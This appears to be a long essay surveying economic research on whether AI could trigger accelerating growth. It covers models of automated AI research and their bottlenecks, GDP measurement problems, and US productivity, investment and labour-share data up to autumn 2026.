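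The paper's best-known result comes from a simulation fitted to recent trends in AI progress. If AI does all software research and 5 percent of everything else, the model reaches a singularity within six years.

The date is so close because the first doubling is so short, as a simpler calculation with only one technology shows. At a sum of 1.32, each doubling takes about 85 percent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take about 6.5 times as long as the first. If the efficiency of AI software is tripling each year, the first doubling takes less than eight months and the singularity arrives after about four years. If the first doubling took twenty years, the singularity would arrive after about 130 years.

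The six-year result therefore depends on software continuing to improve very quickly and on AI doing all software research from the start. It also depends on the estimated returns. If doubling software research effort brought only half a doubling in performance, the sum would be 0.82 and growth would not keep accelerating.

### Experiments that AI cannot skip

The basic condition assumes that tasks substitute for one another fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Unlimited AI work in 5 percent of production could then raise output without limit. If the elasticity is 0.5, the rest of production would hold the one-time gain to roughly 5 to 10 percent.

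Research has weak links too. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines. To develop a cancer drug, the laboratory may have to identify a mutation, work out a protein's structure, find a compound that acts on the protein, and test the compound in cells, animals and people. AI has become very good at predicting protein structures, but patients in a trial still take months or years to respond to treatment.

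He finds that when machines improve slightly, research speeds up in proportion to their share of the budget. If machines account for 30 percent of spending, making them 10 percent better speeds up research by about 3 percent. As machines become more capable, they need less of the budget, so further improvements speed up research less. The table shows, based on his formula, how much faster research could become if machines were infinitely good at the tasks they do, compared with people doing everything on the same budget.

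| Share of research tasks that machines do | Maximum speed-up, elasticity 0.3 | Maximum speed-up, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2.7 times | 4 times |
| 75 percent | 7.2 times | 16 times |
| 90 percent | 27 times | 100 times |
| 99 percent | 720 times | 10,000 times |

Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not prevent accelerating growth if automation advances fast enough. In the table, the limit at an elasticity of 0.5 quadruples each time machines take over half of the remaining tasks. If this keeps happening quickly, research may never stay at one limit for long.

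The most important assumption in the argument is the speed of automation. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have taken over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks in American private business each year. At that pace, automating half of what remains would take forty years. Automation could move much faster in software research because most of it happens on computers, but this is much less likely in drug trials and tests of new materials.

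Even software research needs computing power for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90 percent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. AI researchers might have plenty of ideas but too few chips to test them. New algorithms have also tended to help most in large training runs, so some of the best ideas might be of little use until companies build more data centres.

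### Work that has to happen in order

Most growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, no matter how many there already are. Trammell (2026) considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, published by Epoch AI. No number of engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over.

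If every experiment in AI research takes a month and depends on the result of the last one, a laboratory can run only twelve in a row each year. A million researchers might choose those experiments better than a hundred would, or run other series alongside them, but they could not finish the twelve any sooner.

A large team also has to avoid doing the same work twice. Trammell argues that progress depends partly on tools for dividing up research and combining the results, such as accurate simulators or systems that coordinate many AI agents. If these tools improve as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual models still hold. If they improve more slowly, growth may take longer to accelerate. In the worst case, automating research raises the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

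Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because a new copy can start with everything the others have learned. They may become more intelligent as well as more numerous. But copies of one model tend to share biases, so adding more of them can bring fewer new ideas than adding people with different views.

Trammell still thinks that automating research would probably cause a technological explosion, but he has no estimate of how much these limits would delay it. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time to see when extra agents stop helping.

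Evidence from science so far is mixed. *Bridging Distant Ideas* cites a study of papers published between 1980 and 2025. It found that natural scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics narrowed by nearly 5 percent. The comparison may exaggerate AI's effect on output, since productive scientists may be more likely to adopt new tools. AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein structures, seems to have broadened research instead. After its release, basic research increased on proteins whose structures had been unknown.

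### Whether AI research already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ask whether AI could already keep its own progress accelerating without more people or chips. In September 2026 they concluded that it probably could not. Their calculation has three steps:

1. Research effort at leading AI companies has roughly tripled each year, and so has the efficiency of AI software. They therefore assume that efficiency rises in proportion to effort.
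2. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests.
3. For progress to sustain itself, those 7 points have to triple research effort again. That requires an increase of about 15 percent per point.

They then compare this threshold with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At the time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive, a gain of about 9 percent per point. To meet the threshold, AI would have had to make research roughly ten times as productive.

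The threshold is very uncertain because estimates of how much more efficient AI software becomes each year range from 1.5 to 10 times. At 10 times, the required increase falls to about 7 percent per point, and Anthropic's 9 percent would be enough. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate behind that 9 percent is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and even a doubling over the same 16 points would come to only about 4 percent per point.

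The conclusion that AI research does not yet sustain itself is therefore reasonable but far from certain. AI's effect on research is also growing, so an average since early 2025 may understate how much the newest models help.

The next table gives figures that two AI companies have published about themselves. Both companies benefit if people believe that their models are powerful.

| Company's measure | Reported result | Main weakness |
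|---|---|---|
| Productivity of Anthropic's staff | About 4 times higher with AI | Staff estimated it themselves |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8 times higher in spring 2026 than in 2024 | More code need not mean more progress |
| Anthropic's comparison of research decisions by people and AI | AI did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for 2025 models | Research also involves running experiments and choosing problems |
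| Share of OpenAI's research computing used for AI coding | 100 times higher after six months, as of July 2026 | It measures computing used, and the share probably started very low |

These figures are good evidence that AI has become much more useful in AI research, but they don't measure how much faster research as a whole has become. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish what they spend on staff, experiments and AI researchers, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. This data would make the calculation much more reliable.

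### From faster AI progress to faster economic growth

AI could improve very quickly without speeding up economic growth to a similar degree. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI improve its own algorithms, from the broader abilities that most paid work requires. AI learns most easily where a computer can check the result, as in coding and mathematics. A system could therefore become much better at AI research while making little progress at managing a building site or a hospital ward.

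An acceleration in one narrow area could also stop. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can make it at most twice as fast. Any further improvement has to come from somewhere else, and AI may not be as good at finding it.

AI progress affects economic growth mainly through the work AI can do outside AI research. If better AI takes over more paid work, output rises. If it helps scientists develop better drugs, batteries and machines, productivity rises too. However, EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that new ideas still face barriers to implementation. The Anthropic Institute's model leaves out the feedback from new ideas to better AI, which helps explain why extra research has so little effect in the model by 2030.

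Economic growth can also speed up AI progress by paying for more chips. This already happens within AI companies, whose revenue has roughly tripled each year, though investors still provide much of their funding. Local opposition to data centres can weaken this link, and it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

Without capable robots, faster AI research would mostly bring forward the gains from cognitive automation. If those gains raise output by 50 percent in three years instead of ten, they add about 14 percentage points to annual growth instead of 4, but growth falls back sooner. An intelligence explosion limited to software could therefore cause a short period of double-digit growth without a lasting rise in the growth rate.

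Growth could keep accelerating for longer if AI also designed better robots, and robots built more chip factories, power plants and robots. Forethought estimates about an 80 percent chance that automated chip production could sustain acceleration, compared with 50 percent for software alone. But growth from chip production would start much more slowly, because an AI system can copy new software in minutes, while a new chip factory takes years to build.

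## What people would buy, and what GDP would record

Robots and chip factories could multiply quickly but add little to GDP growth if people soon had all they wanted of the products. Statisticians calculate real GDP growth by weighting each product's growth by its share of spending. If computers account for 2 percent of spending and their output grows by 50 percent in a year, they add 1 percentage point to growth. But when a product's output grows that fast, its price usually falls, and its share of spending can shrink.

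### Why cheap products lose weight

If the price of a product halves and people buy 50 percent more of it, they spend a quarter less on it. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas borrows the economist Luis Garicano's example of artificial light, whose real price fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s. A reader of the essay estimates that each person now uses 13,000 times as much light. If that is right, each person spends only about a third as much on light as people did in 1800, out of a far larger income.

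The same has happened to computing. In *AI and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) reports that payments for the use of computers rose from 2.5 to 3.1 percent of US GDP during the 1990s, then fell to 2 percent over the next 25 years. The share in private business has also fallen by almost a third from its peak. Computers became far more common during those years, but their price fell faster than their number grew.

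Spending on AI is still rising, as spending on computers was in the 1990s. According to the newsletter Import AI, US spending on computing for AI grew from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, or about 2.4-fold a year. *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), a Bank of Canada working paper, estimates that quality-adjusted output grew much faster, by more than 26-fold in each of 2024 and 2025. If demand for AI stops growing faster than its price falls, its share of GDP will shrink too.

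When one part of the economy improves much faster than another, spending and workers often move to the slow part. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. A half-hour string quartet still takes four players half an hour to perform, as it did two centuries ago. As wages rise elsewhere, the players could earn more in other jobs, so the price of a concert has to rise too.

In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) consider an economy that produces only food and string quartets, with productivity growing 5 percent a year in food and 1 percent in music. The table shows a similar case, in which people at first split their spending equally between machine-made goods and human services. Productivity in human services grows 1 percent a year, and the elasticity of substitution between the goods and the services is 0.5.

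| Year | Share of spending on goods, if their productivity grows 5 percent a year | GDP growth | Share of spending on goods, if their productivity grows 20 percent a year | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 percent | 3.0 percent | 50 percent | 9.9 percent |
| 10 | 45 percent | 2.8 percent | 30 percent | 6.1 percent |
| 20 | 40 percent | 2.6 percent | 15 percent | 3.6 percent |
| 30 | 36 percent | 2.4 percent | 7 percent | 2.2 percent |

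In the faster economy, factories keep improving by 20 percent a year, but GDP growth falls from nearly 10 percent to about 2 percent. The economy still becomes 3.5 times as large in twenty years, so it can pass the test of size even though fast growth doesn't last. Weak links in production can slow growth in a similar way, but here the limit comes from what people want to buy.

The result reverses if people readily replace services with goods. At an elasticity of 2, goods take up 85 percent of spending after ten years, and GDP is growing by 17 percent a year, with the rate still rising. How long a boom lasts therefore depends partly on whether machines can make what people want next.

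### Human company or new products

*What will be scarce?* argues that people will increasingly pay for goods and services they value partly because a person provides them, which Imas calls the relational sector. His examples include teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and handmade clothes. Starbucks, for instance, decided that automating its cafes had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas.

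Imas relies mainly on evidence about how spending changes with income. In a 2021 study, Diego Comin and colleagues attributed more than 75 percent of past shifts between sectors to people becoming richer, and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. In 2022, the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and the gap was much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

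He also expects people to pay for status. In experiments he ran with Kristof Madarasz, people offered roughly twice as much for the same product when they learned that a random group would be unable to get it. In a related experiment, making an art print exclusive raised its value by 44 percent if a human had made it, but only 21 percent if AI had. The result fits his claim that people regard AI's work as easy to copy, though what people do when buying prints may not carry over to services such as nursing.

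Philip Trammell takes the argument seriously but doubts its conclusion in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He begins with a consumer whose satisfaction is

10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L is the amount of human services. Goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services only 1. With one unit of each, the consumer spends 9 percent of their money on human services. If goods become ten times as plentiful while human services stay the same, that rises to 99 percent, because another machine-made product is now worth almost nothing.

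The example assumes that nobody invents anything new to buy. Trammell imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 who predict that people will one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts and will spend the rest of their money on singers. A thousand years later, people spend almost nothing on singers, because inventors kept creating products like cars and smartphones that no number of horses could replace. In the United States, arts, entertainment and recreation together make up 1.1 percent of GDP.

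Human company also takes time. Someone who spends the evening at a concert cannot spend it on a more exciting machine-made experience, so people might turn down the concert even if it were free. The rich may compete for status by owning more companies and machines instead of hiring more people. They may also bid for natural beaches, historical objects or uncrowded flight paths, which would make their owners richer. But real GDP doesn't grow when the price of an unchanged beach doubles.

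In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell points out that the spending of today's rich shows only what people buy from today's range of products. Joachim Hubmer's research supports him. Richer Americans do buy more labour-intensive products, but workers' share of income has fallen as the country has grown richer, because firms kept finding new uses for machines. Imas accepts that workers' share may fall and claims only that human work will remain a substantial part of the economy.

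Imas's evidence is more useful for the next decade or two, because schools, hospitals and restaurants already employ tens of millions of people, and most customers are used to dealing with a person. Trammell has the stronger case over a century, though AI could make it apply sooner by speeding up invention, which would also help keep GDP growth high. A large shift towards human services would protect jobs but slow GDP growth, since a therapist cannot see 20 percent more patients every year.

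### If workers could no longer afford the output

A more pessimistic argument is that machines could produce far more than people would buy. Imas describes an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. When machines take over both jobs, the workers lose their income, and total demand drops to 200 items a day even though the machines could produce 10,000.

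For this to happen in a real economy, several things have to be true together:

- Machines replace nearly all paid work within a short time, so wages collapse as a share of income.
- The owners already have almost everything they want, and nobody invents products that tempt them.
- The income they don't spend fails to turn into investment.
- Governments do not give the displaced workers money or a share in the machines.

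Imas works through an example in which GDP falls from 100 to about 52 as automation cuts the labour share from 60 to 5 percent. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive and owners spend 20 cents, so the average fraction of extra income that people spend falls from 0.62 to 0.235. The basic amount that people buy regardless of their income rises only from 38 to 40 as prices fall. GDP is therefore 38 / (1 − 0.62) = 100 before automation and 40 / (1 − 0.235) ≈ 52 afterwards.

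The usual reply is that owners' spending and investment can replace what workers used to spend, since buying a robot creates a sale just as buying a yacht does. In Imas's version with investment, keeping GDP at 100 would require investing more than half of it, compared with 15 percent before automation. Even China invested slightly less than half of its GDP when its investment rate peaked around 2010. But investment would be unusually profitable in an economy where machines can build more machines, and models of explosive growth already assume that owners reinvest a great deal.

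The reply fails if owners have enough of everything and see no future customers for what new machines would make. Lower interest rates normally encourage firms to borrow and invest what others save, but they do not help much when firms lack customers rather than money. If rates cannot fall far enough, some savings go unused, firms cut production, and incomes fall until people save less. In Imas's example, GDP then drops to about 37.

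Wages would also have to fall in total, not only as a share of income. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the labour share falls sharply but total pay hardly changes, so workers as a group could keep buying as much as before. A sudden wave of layoffs could still cause a recession before new investment made up for the lost spending.

*Robots Are Us*, by Seth Benzell and colleagues, describes the opposite danger, that people save too little. Young workers in the model save part of their wages, and those savings pay for new machines and buildings. When software replaces workers, wages and savings fall. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8 percent, then ends up 4.2 percent below where it started. With a much higher saving rate, people end up permanently better off. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, so it is of little use for predicting the 2030s.

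Imas concludes that weak demand could slow AI-driven growth but probably wouldn't make it negative. That seems right, especially since governments could support demand by giving citizens shares in a public investment fund, as Alaska does with its oil money.

### What GDP leaves out

GDP counts what people pay, so a free service such as Wikipedia adds almost nothing to it. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues have proposed a broader measure called GDP-B, which adds the benefit people get from goods beyond what they pay. Brynjolfsson (2025) says this matters most for free goods and new ones. A smartphone, for example, replaces a video camera, a recorder and a set of maps, and GDP may record the lost sales of all three.

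To value AI chatbots, the working paper *What is Generative AI Worth?* asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give one up for a month. The average answer rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026. Across 115 million users, the March average comes to $172 billion a year, or about half a percent of GDP. The total was $56 billion lower in 2025, so including the whole increase in GDP would add less than 0.2 percentage points to growth. Free chatbots are valuable, but the value GDP misses is too small to amount to an economic boom. The median answer was only $11.40, so a minority of enthusiastic users accounts for most of the total.

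GDP also leaves out unpaid work at home. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab explains in an article also called *What is generative AI worth?* that GDP excludes unpaid care for children and elderly people, while accidents and natural disasters can raise it. If a family replaces its paid cleaner with a cheap robot, GDP may fall even though the house is just as clean.

GDP can also mislead when people get something new to enjoy. In Trammell and Jones's example, GDP growth falls from 5 percent towards 1 percent after someone invents string quartets, because people spend more and more on music. Without quartets, GDP would have kept growing at 5 percent forever, but people would have been worse off.

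Longer life may be the most important benefit that GDP would leave out. Conversable Economist suggests that several extra decades of healthy life could matter more to people than AI's effect on growth. GDP would count the price of the drugs that provided those years, and it could even fall if a cure kept people out of hospital.

### Measuring progress by the value of staying alive

Trammell and Jones propose measuring progress by how much people would pay to avoid a small risk of death. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,370 a year to do a job that kills one more of them annually. Together they receive $13.7 million for one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and the US Department of Transportation sets it at $13.7 million.

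People will pay more to stay alive if they expect a better life, whether because of new medicines, cleaner air or more political freedom. But they will also pay more if they are so rich that an extra dollar means little to them. Trammell and Jones use interest rates to separate the two. If people are willing to save at an interest rate of 4.7 percent even though they discount the future by only 1 percent a year, the benefit they get from an extra dollar must be falling by about 3.7 percent a year. In general,

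growth in lifetime wellbeing = growth in the value of a statistical life + discount rate − interest rate

For the United States from 1940 to 2024, one version of the calculation gives

6.0 percent + 1 percent − 4.7 percent = 2.3 percent

At that rate, wellbeing rose about sevenfold. Another version gives a fivefold rise, while the usual method, which infers wellbeing from consumption alone, gives a doubling.

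The idea is sound, but the estimates are too fragile to settle how much life has improved. The main calculation uses an interest rate 1 percentage point above the rate on short-term government debt. If the right rate is 4 points above it, wellbeing would have fallen by more than half since 1940. Even the version with a sevenfold rise shows wellbeing falling by 0.5 percent a year after 1980, which is hard to believe.

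### Different lives at 3 percent growth, familiar lives in a boom

Suppose machine-made goods and services account for 10 percent of spending and grow 20 percent a year, while everything else grows 1.1 percent. GDP then grows 3 percent a year. If new products keep the machine-made share of spending from shrinking, the economy becomes 1.8 times as large in twenty years, compared with 1.5 times at 2 percent growth.

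Daily life could change far more than GDP does. A household robot that costs $3,000 a year and saves a family 15 hours of housework a week adds $3,000 a year to GDP. If the family values its time at $20 an hour, the robot is worth $15,600 a year to them. Free AI tutors would add almost nothing to GDP, even if children learned a lot from them.

Better medicine could matter even more. If new treatments reduced each American's yearly risk of death by 1 in 1,000, they would prevent about one death in nine. At $13.7 million per statistical life, that would be worth $13,700 a year to each person, or nearly 15 percent of GDP for the whole country. GDP would record only what the treatments cost. The benefit might be worth less than this estimate, since most of the people saved would be old.

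A data-centre boom could have the opposite effect. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* reports an estimate that investment by the five largest cloud companies will rise from about $380 billion in 2025 to $755 billion in 2026. If they bought everything from American producers, the increase would add 1.2 percentage points to US growth. The actual contribution is smaller, because they import many of the chips and build some of the data centres abroad.

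Suppose such spending rises fast enough to make GDP grow by 7 percent a year for five years, while the rest of the economy grows by 2 percent a year and all the equipment is made in the United States. GDP ends up 40 percent larger, and data centres account for nearly a quarter of it. Electricians and chip makers do well, but most families can buy only slightly more than before. Their lives change much only if the data centres then provide services that they or their employers find useful.

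The growth would also be hard to sustain, because construction adds to GDP growth only while it keeps increasing. If the companies spent the same amount in the sixth year as in the fifth, GDP growth would drop to about 1.5 percent. If they cut their spending by half, GDP would shrink by about 10 percent.

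## What output, productivity and investment figures show so far

A data-centre boom can raise GDP growth for years before people benefit much from AI, so high growth alone is weak evidence of where the economy is heading. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed looking at several figures together. He worked out which patterns would appear in national statistics if better computers were pushing the economy towards a singularity, then checked American data for them.

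### Signs of an approaching singularity

Nordhaus's model can produce a singularity even if invention doesn't speed up. In a typical simulation, which Hanson describes in *Failed Singularity Model*, the number of workers stays constant, capital becomes 10 percent more productive every year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital (computers and software) is 1.25. Because the elasticity is above 1, capital's share of income grows, and its steady improvement adds more and more to growth.

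A simplified version has only one kind of capital, and investment keeps the capital stock growing as fast as output. Then

growth = yearly improvement in capital × capital share / labour share

The table starts with a capital share of one third and uses the same elasticity.

| Capital share | Growth, if capital improves 4 percent a year | Reached after | Growth, if capital improves 10 percent a year | Reached after |
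|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 percent | 2.0 percent | start | 5.0 percent | start |
| 40 percent | 2.7 percent | 23 years | 6.7 percent | 9 years |
| 50 percent | 4.0 percent | 51 years | 10 percent | 20 years |
| 75 percent | 12 percent | 101 years | 30 percent | 41 years |

Output becomes infinite after about 137 years in the slower case and 55 in the faster one. But in the slower case growth rises by only 0.7 percentage points in the first 23 years, which would be hard to notice in real data.

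Nordhaus looked for six signs:

- Productivity growth keeps rising.
- The capital share climbs towards 100 percent.
- Information capital makes up more and more of the capital stock.
- Capital goods become cheaper at a faster rate.
- The capital stock grows faster than output.
- Wage growth speeds up, even though workers' share of income falls.

By Hanson's count, the data in Nordhaus's original working paper contradicted four of the six predictions. Productivity growth, for example, was slowing. The capital share and the weight of information capital were rising, but so slowly that each would have taken about a century to become dominant. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near.

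His data end before modern AI systems existed, so they cannot show what those systems will do. The tests are still useful because they set out in advance which figures should move and in which direction.

### Output and productivity up to autumn 2026

US real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is how much the economy would grow if it kept up one quarter's pace for a whole year, so it exaggerates short-lived swings. The rate was only 0.2 percent at the end of 2025, according to a chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026).

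The bureau first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4 percent, then raised it to 4.3 percent. Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) attributes the revision largely to new data on software prices. If software is cheaper than statisticians thought, the same spending counts as more software. But the bureau also raised its estimate of current-dollar GDP growth by 0.6 percentage points, so lower prices probably explain only about a third of the 0.9-point revision.

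Labour productivity (output per hour of work) is a better guide to AI's effect than GDP. The table compares its growth in nonfarm businesses over several periods. The figure for 1995 to 2004 comes from the economist Chad Syverson, and the others from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

| Period | Labour productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2 percent |
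| 1995 to 2004 | 2.8 percent |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5 percent |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2 percent |
| 2023 | 2.0 percent |
| 2024 | 3.2 percent |
| 2025 | 2.3 percent |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1 percent |

Productivity growth has clearly picked up since the 2010s, the direction Nordhaus's first test requires. But it has only returned to its post-1947 average, and it was slower in the latest year than in 2024. It averaged 2.5 percent from 2023 to 2025, a little below the rate that computers and the internet helped produce around 2000.

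The latest figure will probably rise, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics published it before the GDP revision. If the whole revision applied to nonfarm businesses, which produce about three quarters of GDP, productivity growth in the third quarter would rise from an annual rate of 3.6 percent to nearly 5 percent, but growth over the full year would rise only to about 2.4 percent. The January edition of the bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) showed a similar gap for the third quarter of 2025, when productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the quarter but 1.9 percent over the year.

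Part of the pick-up may be unrelated to AI. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, describes it as the reversal of a slump after the pandemic, when firms hired faster than their output grew. The average since late 2019 is more reliable than single-year figures because it includes both the slump and the recovery. It is still 0.7 percentage points above that of the previous business cycle.

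It is unclear how much of that comes from AI. In 2025 the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed workers about the time they save with generative AI, and estimated that the technology had raised US labour productivity by up to 1.3 percent since ChatGPT's release. That would be nearly half a percentage point a year, a large part of the improvement. But the estimate relies on workers' own reports of the time they saved, and assumes they used that time to produce more. Most of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect on productivity at their firms.

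### Building data centres and using them

Investment shows AI's influence much more clearly. In the first estimate for the third quarter of 2026, business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7 percent, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). Spending on information processing equipment, which includes computers, grew at 37.4 percent and spending on software at 9.6 percent. The weight of information capital is therefore probably rising quickly, as Nordhaus's third test requires.

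Much of this equipment comes from abroad. When an American company buys a $3 million server from Taiwan, statisticians add $3 million to investment and subtract the same amount as an import, so the purchase adds nothing to US GDP. Only the American part of a data centre counts towards GDP, such as the building, the wiring and any equipment made in the country. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that a surge in imports of chips and other AI goods held back growth in the third quarter.

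Imports could roughly halve the contribution of equipment and software investment to GDP growth. If information processing equipment and software each account for 2 percent of GDP, then at the growth rates just given, equipment adds about 0.75 percentage points to annual growth and software adds 0.2. Together, they make up more than a quarter of the 3.4 percent in the first estimate. If two thirds of the additional equipment is imported, the combined contribution falls to about 0.45 points. The shares are only illustrative, and this rough calculation leaves out data-centre buildings.

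Investment in AI may also displace other investment. Housing investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3 percent in the same quarter. Rainey says data centres displaced home building, while Boston 25 News attributes the fall to high mortgage rates. Both could be right, since heavy borrowing for data centres can help keep interest rates high.

Growth from using AI should show up in the accounts as higher productivity among AI's customers, including those that have built nothing. If an insurer pays $1 million for AI services, that payment is a business cost and does not add to GDP in the way a new building does. GDP rises if the insurer handles more claims with the same staff, or if it needs fewer people and they find useful work at other firms.

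Robots have not yet transformed American manufacturing, where productivity rose by only 0.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. That figure is weak evidence about office work, where people use AI most.

### Workers' share of income

The capital share has moved more clearly than the other signs in the direction Nordhaus described. The labour share in nonfarm businesses was 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. A broader measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of all income in the economy, fell to 49.6 percent. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of that income. The share going to corporate profits reached a record, according to International Business Times' *Workers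 Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

AI could produce this pattern. Korinek and colleagues point out that firms need time to add capital, so the owners of existing capital receive part of AI's gains at first. But as GDN Online notes, the labour share has been falling for decades, partly because unions have weakened and well-paid jobs have moved abroad. Its record low is therefore weak evidence about AI.

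Wages do not fit Nordhaus's pattern. In his model, workers become more valuable as machines improve. At an elasticity of 1.25, wages grow four fifths as fast as output per worker, so wage growth speeds up when output growth does. In the United States, hourly pay adjusted for consumer prices grew by 2.2 percent in 2024, 1.4 percent in 2025 and 1.0 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Wage growth has slowed while the labour share has fallen, which fits weak bargaining power or rapid replacement of workers better than it fits his singularity.

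Employment data show a possible effect on young workers but no general loss of jobs. In an August 2026 update to their "Canaries" study, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found no widespread displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Firms may have stopped hiring beginners for work that AI can do, though the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom also hurt young workers in fields such as software. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who linked Danish workers' use of chatbots to official records, found no significant effect on earnings or hours in the first two years after ChatGPT's release. Their study covers earlier AI systems and a different country, so it does not contradict the newer American result. Total hours worked in American nonfarm businesses rose by 0.2 percent in the year to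 the third quarter of 2026.

### Telling a small effect from the start of a large one

AI does so little of the economy's work today that even a very useful system would barely affect national figures. Korinek and colleagues start all their scenarios with AI involved in about 1.4 percent of work in mid-2026. If AI cut the cost of that work by a third, the total gain so far would be about half a percent of output. Spread over the three and a half years since ChatGPT's release, that is less than 0.15 percentage points a year, far too little to separate from the effects of the pandemic, interest rates and ordinary data revisions.

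Korinek and colleagues think the muted labour-market data fit two interpretations. AI's effects may stay small, or the economy may be at the very beginning of a more extreme change. In their model, almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027.

By early 2029, the figures for 2028 should make it possible to tell the modest scenario from the extreme one. The published results for 2030 imply that GDP at the start of 2029 would be about 1 percent higher than without AI in the modest scenario, 5 percent in the substantial one and 17 percent in the extreme one. Average annual growth from mid-2026 to the end of 2028 would be roughly 2.5, 4 and 8 percent, respectively. Average growth below 4 percent would be strong evidence against the extreme scenario.

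GDP alone would not distinguish the modest scenario from the substantial one, because more data-centre construction could also raise growth to 4 percent for a while. Productivity in industries that use AI heavily but do not supply it, such as insurance, accounting and law, would be more informative. If it grew by 4 or 5 percent a year without a fall in sales, AI would be the likely cause. If rapid growth came only from chip makers and builders, most of the benefits would not yet have appeared.

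The labour share will be a more useful sign of AI's effect on the economy in 2030 than in 2028. In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, it falls by about 1, 4 or 15 percentage points by the start of 2030. In the first published figures for 2026, the labour share for nonfarm businesses already fell from 54.1 percent in the first quarter to 53.0 percent in the third. Another fall of that size would prove little, but a ten-point fall in four years would be far larger than any in the postwar record. A large shift of jobs from offices to construction and care, together with rising unemployment among office workers, would also suggest that AI is remaking the economy.

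Growth could still accelerate after 2030 even if the figures up to then look ordinary. In the slower version of Nordhaus's model, the growth rate takes half a century to double. Capable robots could also arrive after 2030 and start a boom that earlier figures gave no sign of. But the later a boom starts, the less time it has to remake the economy by the mid-2040s.

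## What forecasters and financial markets expect

For several years, national statistics will not be enough to tell whether AI is having a small effect or the start of a large one. Meanwhile, economists and AI executives have published forecasts, thousands of people have answered surveys, and a few people have bet money on the outcome.

### Who forecasts what

Moll and Imas collect several of the highest predictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February 2026 that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more in the coming decade.

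Elon Musk has been vaguer. In August 2026 he endorsed a post in which Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean an economy that doubles every year, but it could also mean two doublings in a decade, which would require growth of only 15 percent a year.

Cunningham lists lower forecasts by Misch and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and by Filippucci and colleagues at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

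| Source | Date | Growth per year | Period | Assumes very capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | 30 percent or more | Following decade | Yes |
| Musk, endorsing Douglas | August 2026 | 15 percent or more, if "doublings" means at least two | 2030s | Not stated |
| Amodei | February 2026 | 10 to 15 percent | Coming years | Yes |
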